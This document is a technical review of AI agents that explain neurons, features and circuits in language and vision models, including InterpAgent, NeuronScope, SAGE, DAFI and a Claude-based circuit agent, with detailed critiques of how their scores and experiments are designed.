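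The opposite error happens when SIEVE rejects a correct label because the generator drew the concept badly. Ji and colleagues tried SIEVE on a classifier for satellite images, which look very different from the generated ones. The average activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a classifier of ordinary scenes. A low rate for the satellite classifier might mean that the label is wrong or that Stable Diffusion can't draw a convincing aerial view.

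Revising the labels doesn't solve the problem if the search still rewards only strong responses. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a new label in each of ten rounds, based on how strongly images of earlier labels activated the neuron. This can correct a poor start, as when LINE moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". A final step proposes a broader label, such as "physical exercise", in case the earlier ones are too specific. But LINE returns whichever label has the highest average activation, so it will usually reject a broad label that correctly includes some weaker responses.

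Checking the label against the neuron's exemplars would catch many of these narrow labels with little extra work. It might also have exposed MAIA's underwater mistake.

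## Agents that test competing explanations of language-model features

An agent that studies a language model can write its own test inputs without an image generator. For example, it can write one sentence about a broken printer in formal English and another in casual French, and control exactly what differs between them. InterpAgent, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, tests explanations of features on matched texts and also searches for features worth explaining. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say it keeps several hypotheses in competition, which should make the agent less likely to settle on its first idea.

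### The explaining loop

InterpAgent's loop for explaining features starts with one or more hypotheses, which can come from the user, an existing label or a language model that has read the feature's exemplars. The loop tests each hypothesis on twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched controls, then averages the hypothesis's ranks on the seven measures below. The language model uses the failures and the weakest measures to write a revised hypothesis, which has to differ from earlier attempts.

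| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Detection | Can a language model use the hypothesis to tell five activating texts from five others? |
| Fuzzing | Does a language model think that one or two highlighted words in an activating text fit the hypothesis? |
| Surprisal | Does a language model think that activating texts fit the hypothesis better than other texts do? |
| Embedding | Is the hypothesis closer in meaning to activating texts than to other texts? |
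| Judge | How well does a language model think the hypothesis describes the exemplars? |
| p-value | Could the gap in activation between the two groups of texts be due to chance? |
| Cohen's d | How large is that gap, in standard deviations? |

The last two measures are nearly the same, so a hypothesis that separates the texts well gets credit twice. Fuzzing highlights random words, so a precise hypothesis should often get the answer "no", but every "no" lowers its score.

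In the main experiments, the loop produces one revision per round for up to four rounds, which leaves up to five candidates including the original. It discards few of them. The system is supposed to filter out dominated hypotheses, meaning those for which another hypothesis does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, but the published rankings still include some.

Competition between the hypotheses is also limited. According to the published prompt, the standard loop revises a single hypothesis and ranks all the versions at the end. By default it stops after three rounds, or sooner if the hypothesis predicts at least 80% of the test texts correctly and a language-model critic is at least 85% confident. The paper instead describes stopping once the same hypothesis stays in the lead.

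Both rules check the results after every round, which gives a wrong hypothesis several chances to pass. If it had a 5% chance each time and the rounds were independent, it would pass at least once in five rounds 23% of the time. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence from paired ablations and lets researchers stop at any point without raising the rate of false positives.

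### The French feature, round by round

The paper's main example is the feature with the one-shot label about knowledge, technology and troubleshooting. The table gives its scores in the order the agent wrote the hypotheses. A lower average rank is better.

| Hypothesis | Detection | Fuzzing | Surprisal | Embedding | Judge | p-value | Cohen's d | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
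| One-shot label | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Round 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 | <0.001 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Round 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.40 | <0.001 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Round 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.879 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Round 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The first revision made the important correction by describing colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The separation between the two groups of texts then rose from zero to more than two standard deviations.

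The later rounds mostly reworded the hypothesis. All four revisions describe informal French about technology, yet Cohen's d ranges from −0.72 to 2.53. In round 3, the texts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did. Hypotheses this similar can hardly differ that much in quality, so much of the difference probably comes from the particular texts the language model wrote.

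Round 2 came first only because of the fuzzing measure. Rounds 1 and 2 have the same average rank over the other six measures.

None of the five hypotheses is simply "informal French", so none would have led the agent to test whether technology matters at all. A casual French text about cooking or an English text about a broken printer would test this. If the cooking text activated the feature strongly and the printer text didn't, the agent could drop technology from the label.

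### When two labels both score well

InterpAgent reports several meanings for a feature if at least two hypotheses with different meanings score well and none dominates the others. For one feature in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, the hypothesis "coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29, and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had an average rank of 2.57.

The first label came from the system's search for features, and the second was the one-shot label. The refinement loop's four revisions all ranked lower, and they added conditions instead of separating them. All four combined pharmacology with geometry, and three also mentioned Spanish word forms.

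Keeping both labels is better than forcing them into one, but a close ranking doesn't show that the feature has two meanings, because one label might be only partly right. The evidence for the medical label is fairly weak (Cohen's d = 0.99, p = 0.064), compared with d = 13.07 for code and equations. Testing the feature on medical texts without equations, and on code with no medical content, would help determine whether it has both meanings.

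### How often refinement won

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared one-shot labels with refined ones on Gemma-2 features, using the same language model to write both. A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently improves on the one-shot label.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original label is compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The next table shows the percentage of features for which each version ranked first.

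| Model and layer | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 1,500 |

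The Claude and Gemini results are close to 20% in every column. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won about twice as often as any single revision at layer 13, and the first revision rarely won.

The chance rate could be lower than 80%, though. If the four revisions of a feature's label are about equally good, they act more like a single competitor, and the original should win closer to half the time. By that standard, Claude and Gemini improved on their first labels. The win rates don't show which standard is right. A better test would compare only the original and the final revision, on new texts that neither was written for.

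The paper also says that improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. This was true of the French feature, but in the table, rounds 3 and 4 together win about as often as rounds 1 and 2, and more often for GPT-4o mini.

Refinement is cheap. With GPT-4o mini, each feature took 13 calls to the language model and cost about $0.006, roughly 30 times as much as a one-shot label. With GPT-5.4, refinement would cost an estimated $0.12 per feature, still far less than MAIA's cost of roughly $1 per neuron.

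### How InterpAgent chooses features

InterpAgent's search for features starts from groups of prompts about different topics or in different languages.

For each prompt, code records the activation of every feature in a layer. It rescales these activations and compresses them into at most 200 dimensions. It then builds a nearest-neighbour graph by linking each prompt to the 15 prompts with the most similar activations, and looks for clusters of closely linked prompts.

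The next step compares the groups statistically, correcting the significance test for the number of features and ranking features higher when their differences are strong and specific. A language model then checks whether each remaining feature is relevant to the topic.

The graph separates languages better than two standard clustering methods, but not very well. On a scale where random grouping scores 0 and perfect grouping scores 1, it scored 0.32 for 20 languages, while the other methods scored 0.13 and 0.12. In a smaller test with 17 languages, it produced 271 clusters and scored 0.02. These low scores may not matter much, because the published formula for comparing activations uses the prompts' topic labels, not the clusters.

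The language model's check rejected most of the candidates that the statistical tests found. It kept 69 of 8,353 across five language families, and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages.

### Features that are easy to name

This procedure almost certainly favours features that are easy to name. The user names the topics before the search begins, so a feature can stand out only if it differs between those topics. The language model then has to identify the connection.

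The explaining loop also filters features by topic. Before writing any hypothesis, a language model checks whether the feature's exemplars and the output words most associated with it relate to the topics under study, and the investigation ends if they don't. The loop runs a second check after the first hypothesis. As a result, it may never run experiments on a feature whose meaning would become clear only after several of them.

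Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suggest in *Multi-Shot AutoInterp* that some features may seem uninterpretable only because researchers tried to explain them in a single attempt. Their agents refine explanations through targeted experiments. If the paper is right, InterpAgent's early filter discards some of the features that would benefit most from InterpAgent's explanation loop.

The filter makes sense when a user wants only features about Spanish, but it becomes a problem if someone treats the features that pass it as typical. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show that the selected features respond more to their own topic than to random prompts, but this is largely what they selected them for. Running the explaining loop on a random sample of rejected features would show how many of them also have good explanations.

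Weight-sparse transformers have most of their connections set to zero, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. InterpAgent searched one of these models for neurons that respond to 16 kinds of Python syntax and found candidates for all 16. But it missed two of the four neurons that researchers had earlier identified by hand as helping the model close quotation marks.

One of the missing neurons responds to both single and double quotes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say they expected to miss it because it doesn't distinguish between the two. But it should still have distinguished either one from most of the other categories, so the preference for specific features probably lowered its ranking. A user with a single category for "quotation marks" might have found it immediately. The other missing neuron acts on a quantity that the search didn't measure.

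The explaining loop then tested neurons from 14 of the categories. Its hypotheses predicted 75% of the test texts correctly on average, and 12 of the 14 did better than 50%. According to the abstract, the loop improves on one-shot labels for both weight-sparse transformers and Gemma-2, but the paper reports no one-shot results for the weight-sparse model.

Being easy to name is weak evidence that a feature matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that simple baselines were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four standard measures. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, raise a related concern about choosing features by comparing groups of prompts. A feature that is more active in reasoning texts may respond only to words common in them, such as "therefore". They test this by inserting such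 words into other texts.

### NeuronScope: splitting an explanation into parts

InterpAgent refines its hypotheses before it checks whether a feature has several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for several meanings first, which should prevent labels that combine unrelated topics such as pharmacology and geometry.

In NeuronScope, GPT-4o reads a neuron's exemplars and writes broad explanations that include every plausible cue. It then splits them into statements with one condition each. Code groups statements with similar meanings and picks the most central one from each group. GPT-4o refines each of these separately for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round. A smaller model predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and NeuronScope keeps the version whose predicted activations correlate best with the real ones.

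Refinement raised NeuronScope's average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, including from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The main experiments compare NeuronScope only with a version that lacks refinement. Both versions use the same groups, so the experiments don't measure whether splitting helps. Some of the gain may come from picking the highest of up to 40 scores, since the selection and the final evaluation use the same measure.

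The code groups GPT-4o's sentences, not the texts that activate the neuron, so the number of groups may differ from the number of meanings. NeuronScope's full example is neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. One of the three initial explanations was that the neuron responds to words like "calculate" and "compute". The other two were about comments and faulty code.

None of NeuronScope's six final explanations for this neuron mentions calculation. The grouping step presumably treated the statements about calculation as outliers and dropped them before they could be tested on the neuron, so the system may have missed one of the neuron's meanings. It also counted some meanings more than once, since three of the six explanations concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and two concern faulty or unfinished code.

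For a second neuron, NeuronScope gives three explanations: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each explanation includes the one before it. They look more like guesses about how broadly the neuron responds than like separate meanings. A good way to distinguish them would be to test the neuron on the name of another university town, then on the name of a town with no notable institution.

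The refinement prompt wouldn't lead GPT-4o to such a test. It contains earlier explanations with their scores and a request to improve the best one, but no texts on which that explanation failed. InterpAgent at least has access to specific mistakes when it revises an explanation.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also gives one feature several labels. For a feature in GPT-2 XL, it lists quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, which are much easier to accept as separate meanings.

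### SAGE: accepting and rejecting hypotheses in parallel

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing several hypotheses at once. GPT-5 reads ten exemplars of a feature and writes four initial hypotheses. It is prompted to include at least one about what does not activate the feature, so there may be only three explanations of what does.

Each hypothesis then gets its own series of tests. In each turn, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and uses the result to choose what happens next:

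- accept the hypothesis if the activation is strong;
- refine it if the prediction was partly right;
- keep it and write a different test if the result contradicts it;
- reject it if tests keep failing.

Testing ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or at the turn limit. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, can request more tests, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation.

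SAGE can keep several meanings for one feature, but the hypotheses don't really compete. A line of Python that locks a shared resource would support both "Python code" and "code for locking resources", and SAGE could accept both. To distinguish them, it needs a text for which they make different predictions, such as a Python program with no locks or a lock in C++.

SAGE sometimes tests competing explanations of a feature. One feature's automatic label on the website Neuronpedia was English contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation from either, and narrowed the label to "can't". For another feature, it confirmed that program code for locks activates the feature but a sentence about locking a door doesn't.

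Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia-style labels on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets. Texts written from SAGE's explanations activated the features more often in every layer. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was 0.67 with SAGE and 0.12 with the labels. SAGE improved predictions of activations on other texts by less, and it did not improve them in one layer.

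The success rate uses only positive tests, so it tends to be higher for narrow labels. The Gemma-2 agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* also ran experiments, but only matched a one-shot labeller. How much running experiments helps evidently depends a good deal on the agent and the measure.

### DAFI: repairing one explanation

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI, which refines one explanation at a time. Each explanation covers what activates the feature, which words the feature makes more likely, and how the two are connected. One feature, for example, responds to tourism and makes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely, so describing only its trigger or only its effect would be incomplete.

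After each round, code checks which parts failed and the agent makes the smallest repair that the evidence supports. It runs for up to ten rounds and returns the best version.

To avoid starting with a narrow set of ideas, DAFI can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}" and check which ones activate the feature. This would have helped FIND's agents, which kept trying "apple" and "dog". The method can miss features that need a longer context, though the agent can change the template. Explanations that started this way improved from 72.7% to 88.5% on DAFI's input score, while those that started from Neuronpedia's exemplars improved from 82.1% to 91.4%.

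The input score combines two success rates: how often texts that fit the description activate the feature, and how often similar texts just outside it do not. The second rate is a good check for descriptions that are too narrow. When texts just outside the description activate the feature, the description probably needs to be broader, but the repair DAFI lists for this failure is to add exclusions, which would narrow it further.

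The agent also learns from earlier features by saving successful repairs and turning common patterns into general advice. After 120 features, the share of new features for which all three parts passed had risen from 58% to 92%, with most of the improvement in the first 20. This learning presumably makes the agent better at finding familiar kinds of explanation, but could also make it slower to consider unfamiliar ones.

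### Whether several hypotheses beat one

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's single explanation scored 91.4% on the input measure, compared with 78.3% for SAGE's parallel hypotheses. Refining one explanation instead of testing several can't explain the whole difference, because DAFI's first drafts averaged 82.1% before any refinement. Unlike SAGE, DAFI also repairs its explanations to improve this score.

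Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 94.0% on a smaller set of 25 features with no budget limit, but used more than 17 times as many tokens as DAFI. With a limit based on DAFI's usage, it scored 84.0% and still used about four times as many tokens.

An experiment with SAGE comes closest to directly testing whether considering several hypotheses helps. Its prediction accuracy rose slightly with the number of starting hypotheses, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen, but the experiment didn't include starting with one. NeuronScope and InterpAgent provide less direct evidence, because NeuronScope's comparison keeps the number of explanations fixed and InterpAgent's candidates are mostly successive versions of the same idea.

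None of these studies shows that holding several hypotheses at once beats refining one, or the reverse. A fair comparison would give both methods the same language model, exemplars and number of tests, then score the resulting explanations on new texts. It would also need to check that the hypotheses make different predictions, because five versions of "informal French about technology" would give the agent little more to test than one.

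## A circuit agent set against published human analyses

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that writes several hypotheses about a component before each set of experiments. The published examples show whether those hypotheses predict different results. The agent works on circuits that researchers have already explained by hand, so each of its answers can be compared with a human one.

### The task and the loop

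The best known of these circuits carries out indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the Mary and John sentence with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, and noted that their checks pointed to gaps in the explanation. Haklay and colleagues use 18 of those heads.

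The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. For each component, it receives 20 prompts from the task, the token position to examine and some starting results. It then runs its usual four or five rounds of hypotheses and experiments, giving a reason for each experiment it requests. Once every component has a description, Claude groups those with similar functions without running any more experiments.

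### What the agent tested on one head

The paper includes one full round on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), which Wang and colleagues call a name mover because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The starting results already showed most of this. At the final "to", the head put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph when Gregory was giving him something, and 0.87 on Ryan when Kenneth was the giver. The logit lens often gave the recipient's name a probability above 0.9.

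The agent wrote five hypotheses:

1. the head finds the recipient after a verb of giving;
2. it finds whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb;
3. it finds the first person in "X and Y", unless that person is the subject;
4. it attends to names at particular positions in the sentence;
5. it combines a verb of giving with the word "to" to find the indirect object.

The first and last hypotheses are nearly the same, but the others differ in ways that a sentence can test. The next table gives the name each hypothesis predicts the head will attend to, leaving out the fourth, which is too vague to predict much. The last column is for the published explanation, in which other heads suppress the repeated name and the name mover copies the other. The first two test sentences come from the round on head 9.9, and the other two come from the paper's further examples of the agent's IOI experiments.

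| Sentence | Recipient of giving | Whoever isn't acting | First-named, unless subject | Name that occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to | neither | Michael | neither | Michael |
| Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to | Jennifer | Jennifer | Jennifer | Jennifer |
| Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to | James | James | neither | James |
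| David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave … | David | David | David | neither |

The first sentence is a good test. If the head attends to Michael, it can't depend on verbs of giving or simply pick the first name. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because the sentence changes both the verb and the order of the names.

The agent also made a practical mistake when it asked for the attention pattern at token 10 in this sentence and in two similar ones that are a word shorter. Unless the tokenizer split one of the names, the agent examined at least one sentence at the wrong word. The agent could have caught this with its tool for looking up token positions.

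The second sentence was supposed to test whether the order of the names matters, but it can't, because the recipient comes first and so every hypothesis predicts Jennifer. Putting the recipient second would have tested this, as in "Stephen and Jennifer went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to".

The agent chose the third sentence to see what happens when both people act. This sentence could refute the idea that the head finds the person who hasn't acted yet, since James has read the letter. That idea still appears in the agent's final answer for head 9.9, as a reason such a head would be useful.

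The David and Lisa sentence may be the most valuable of the four. In an ordinary IOI prompt, the person acting is also the only person whose name occurs twice, so the agent's explanation and the published one predict the same thing. Here both names occur twice. The agent's stated reason was to compare position with identity, so it may not have chosen the sentence to separate the two explanations. The friend is also a possible recipient, which makes the result harder to interpret. A clearer test would be "Mary and John went to the store. John was thirsty, so the clerk gave a drink to". The published explanation predicts Mary, but the agent's gives no reason to prefer her because neither she nor John is acting.

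The final answer for head 9.9 describes a rule for finding the person who isn't acting and doesn't mention repeated names. It therefore credits the head with a selection that other heads largely make. An agent that studies each head separately can easily make this mistake.

### When a test went against the agent

Another experiment used the text "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The agent wanted to "confirm" that the head responds to grammatical roles and not to the meaning of giving, in which case it should also activate for companies. But according to the final answer for head 9.9, the head does not activate for companies or other non-human entities, and the agent narrowed its description to human names.

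The agent tested its hypothesis about grammar on a case that could have contradicted it, and changed its conclusion when the result did. This counts against the claim that agents only look for confirmation.

The conclusion is still probably wrong. After "sent a proposal to", the next word should be "the", so a head that copies the next word wouldn't be expected to copy "client" yet. The prompt "Google and Microsoft discussed terms. Google sent a proposal to" would have been a fairer test. Head 9.9 also belongs to another of the six circuits, which completes acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE", the head copies the "O" from "Officer", so it isn't limited to human names.

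The agent also concluded that the head carries information about position and not about who the person is, because patching didn't transfer specific names. Its logit-lens results contradict this, since a head that gives one name a probability near 1 is carrying that name. The circuit has two other name movers, which might have kept the original answer in place when the agent patched this one. The agent may have drawn such a firm conclusion from a weak result because its instructions emphasized position.

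Haklay and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the agent seriously tests whether its hypotheses generalise. The examples support that, although the behaviour is partly due to the prompt, which tells the agent to "refine or falsify" its hypotheses and to use new sentences. The examples are also only a handful from 6,382 tool calls, presumably picked because they illustrate the point well. They show that the agent sometimes runs tests that could disprove its hypotheses, but not how often it does so.

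### Six circuits and three scores

The comparison with human explanations covers six circuits from earlier papers.

| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | The recipient's name |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | The recipient's name |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | An end year later than the start year |
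| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | The last letter of a three-letter acronym |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | The colour of an object described earlier |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | The object in a given box |

Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores. One is component functionality accuracy. GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the best match from the human-written descriptions of component groups. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right group.

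Cluster functionality accuracy works the same way for the agent's own groups. GPT-5 matches each group's description to a human one, and the group's score is the share of its components that belong in the matched human group. The final score is the average over groups, so a group of one counts as much as a group of nine. If the single component is right and three of the nine are right, the score is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 67%, although only four of the ten components are right.

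Component assignment accuracy is the share of components that fall in matching groups when the agent's groups are paired with the human groups to give the most overlap. The descriptions don't affect it.

The team ran the agent three times on each circuit and grouped each run's descriptions five times. The agent usually scored fairly high but rarely matched the human explanations perfectly. A one-shot labeller using the same model did about as well.

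The scores are easier to earn than they sound because GPT-5 must pick one of only two to seven descriptions, so a vague or partly wrong explanation can still count as correct. GPT-5 would almost certainly match the agent's answer for head 9.9 to the name movers, despite the answer's mistakes about human names and position. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLP layers, so knowing the type of component is enough to pick the right group. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so putting every head in that group would score 63%.

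Claude also gets help with grouping because it groups the components at each token position separately, as the human researchers did. In the IOI circuit, the heads that copy information from the previous token work at the position just after the first mention of the person who later acts. Claude can't mix them up with the other heads, which work at other positions.

### What the one-shot labeller already had

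In most of the earlier comparisons, the one-shot labeller received only exemplars, but Haklay and colleagues gave theirs results from all the main tools on ten prompts, including activation patching with ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts. Their comparison is therefore between experiments that an agent chose and experiments chosen in advance by researchers who knew which ones tend to be useful on these circuits.

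The agent's extra work was also unlikely to improve its score. Much of it tested how heads behave on other verbs, kinds of entities and sentence structures, but the human descriptions mostly cover what each head does on the task's own prompts. The agent gets no credit for correctly discovering that a head also does something else, and if it centres its description on that discovery, GPT-5 may match the description to the wrong group.

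The tie counts against the claim that letting an agent choose its own experiments makes its explanations of these circuits noticeably better, though it doesn't show that the agent's choices were useless. If those choices had led to a much better understanding of what each head does on the task, even a lenient score should have risen a little, at least on circuits with room to improve.

### Human labels that don't fit

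The agent may sometimes have lost points for correct answers. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

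That is still far more often than chance, since a token in the middle of a paragraph has dozens of earlier tokens to attend to. The original label also came from an analysis of IOI prompts, where the head might behave more regularly. "Previous-token head" is probably a fair label for part of what the head does, but an agent that doesn't readily use it isn't obviously wrong.

The entity-tracking circuit has a bigger problem in its largest group, 40 "value fetcher" heads that are supposed to find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of them.

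Head 24.5 did so in 17% of examples. The sample prompt has seven boxes, so a head that picked an object at random would do so about 14% of the time. When the team applied the logit lens to this head's output, the top prediction was one of the wrong objects 66% of the time. An accurate description of the head might be that it often promotes the wrong object. None of the four human descriptions is similar, so GPT-5 would have to match it to one that doesn't fit.

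The comparison was supposed to save the work of going back to the subject model. These cases mean that someone still has to do that work to find out whether the agent is right when it disagrees with the researchers, though they don't mean that it usually is.

### Hypotheses from memory

Another problem with using the IOI circuit as a test is that Claude can already recall the answer. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access, and asked which heads were in the circuit and what each one did.

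The printed answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group. It leaves out the two heads that make the correct name less likely, adds one head that isn't in the published circuit and lists another under two roles. GPT-5, the judge, recalled less of the circuit. It got the main name movers right but mixed up some of the early heads. It also attributed the research to Anthropic, although most of the authors worked at Redwood Research.

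An agent that already knows the published explanation can propose it as a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Its choice of hypotheses would then look much better than it would on an unfamiliar circuit. Its tests would also look successful, because a correct hypothesis will pass almost any test.

It's hard to tell from the outside whether this happened. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during an investigation, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, though the one-shot labeller did call head 9.9 a "name mover". The agent's own answer for that head reads less like recall, because someone reciting the paper would have mentioned repeated names and wouldn't have claimed that the head carries only position. Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit as a whole, even though Claude could have listed most of the answers.

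Claude can also make a good guess without having memorised the answer. Each time the team asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often described a plausible mechanism anyway. In this description, early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the links, and later heads look up the box in the question and copy the object. This broadly agrees with the published explanation, and much of it follows from the task, since any model that answers correctly has to connect objects with boxes.

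Knowledge of one circuit also helps an agent analyze others. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that the overall IOI algorithm stays much the same across training and model size, even when individual heads change. Five of the seven groups of heads in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit have the same names as groups in GPT-2 small's. An agent with knowledge of the GPT-2 circuit can therefore start on the Pythia circuit with a short list of likely roles and only has to work out which heads fill them.

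Taking hypotheses from published work is reasonable. A human researcher who has read about name movers will also look for them in a new model, and will often be right. It becomes a problem only when the agent considers nothing else, or when someone treats its score on famous circuits as evidence of how it would do on new ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* explains that HyVE's benchmark includes a circuit from a paper published after the models' reported training cutoffs to limit the second problem.

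### Shuffling the results

To find out how much Claude relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. For each result, they made a shuffled copy and mixed the two:

noisy result = (1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

With attention patterns, for example, the shuffled copy has the same weights on randomly chosen tokens. The original result is unchanged when α is 0 and completely replaced when α is 1. The team tested seven values of α three times each. Accuracy barely changed at first, then fell clearly for both the agent and the one-shot labeller once α was above 0.7.

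A system that only recited the published circuit wouldn't have been affected, so the fall shows that both systems use the results, but not where their hypotheses came from.

The flat part of the curve is ambiguous, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have found the real pattern despite the noise. Finding it is easier than the value 0.7 suggests. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on Ryan. With α at 0.7, about 0.26 stays on Ryan and about 0.61 moves to a random word. The random word now ranks first, but if the team shuffled each result separately, it will be a different word in every prompt. The correct name will rank second nearly every time, so anyone comparing ten prompts could spot the pattern.

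The steep fall in accuracy under heavy noise is ambiguous too. The agent's prompt instructs it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it should abandon a memorized answer, even a correct one, when the results contradict it. Accuracy would then fall under heavy noise even if the agent's hypotheses came from memory when the results were clean. Accuracy would also fall if the agent had memorized the list of possible roles and used the results only to choose between them.

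A more direct test would be to give the agent the wrong head number. The team could tell the agent it was studying head 9.9 but send it results from head 7.3, which suppresses the repeated name. The agent would describe a name mover if it relied on its memory, or suppression if it relied on the results. Its first set of hypotheses would be especially revealing because it writes them before running any experiments of its own.

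### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score the agent's groups without human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change what the model predicts.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The KQ weights (for key and query) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the OV weights (for output and value) determine what it writes. The method swaps each set separately between two heads and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two effects:

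dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. The team averaged it across 40 prompts from the task.

It makes sense to measure both effects because name movers and the heads that counteract them attend to the same names but write opposite things. Swapping their KQ weights might do very little, but swapping their OV weights should make a clear difference.

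The distances then go into a silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

so a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to some other group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads.

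| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

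The greater-than circuit isn't included, presumably because all its heads are in one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

On average, the agent's groups are much better than random ones and mostly worse than the human ones. Again, the agent is not consistently better than the one-shot labeller. Its average is higher on the two IOI circuits and lower on the other three, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

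The random groups may be too easy to beat. They match the systems' groups in size, but the paper doesn't mention separating heads by token position, as Claude's grouping step does. If the random groups mix positions, some of the agent's advantage comes from information the researchers gave it. A fairer baseline would shuffle heads only within each position.

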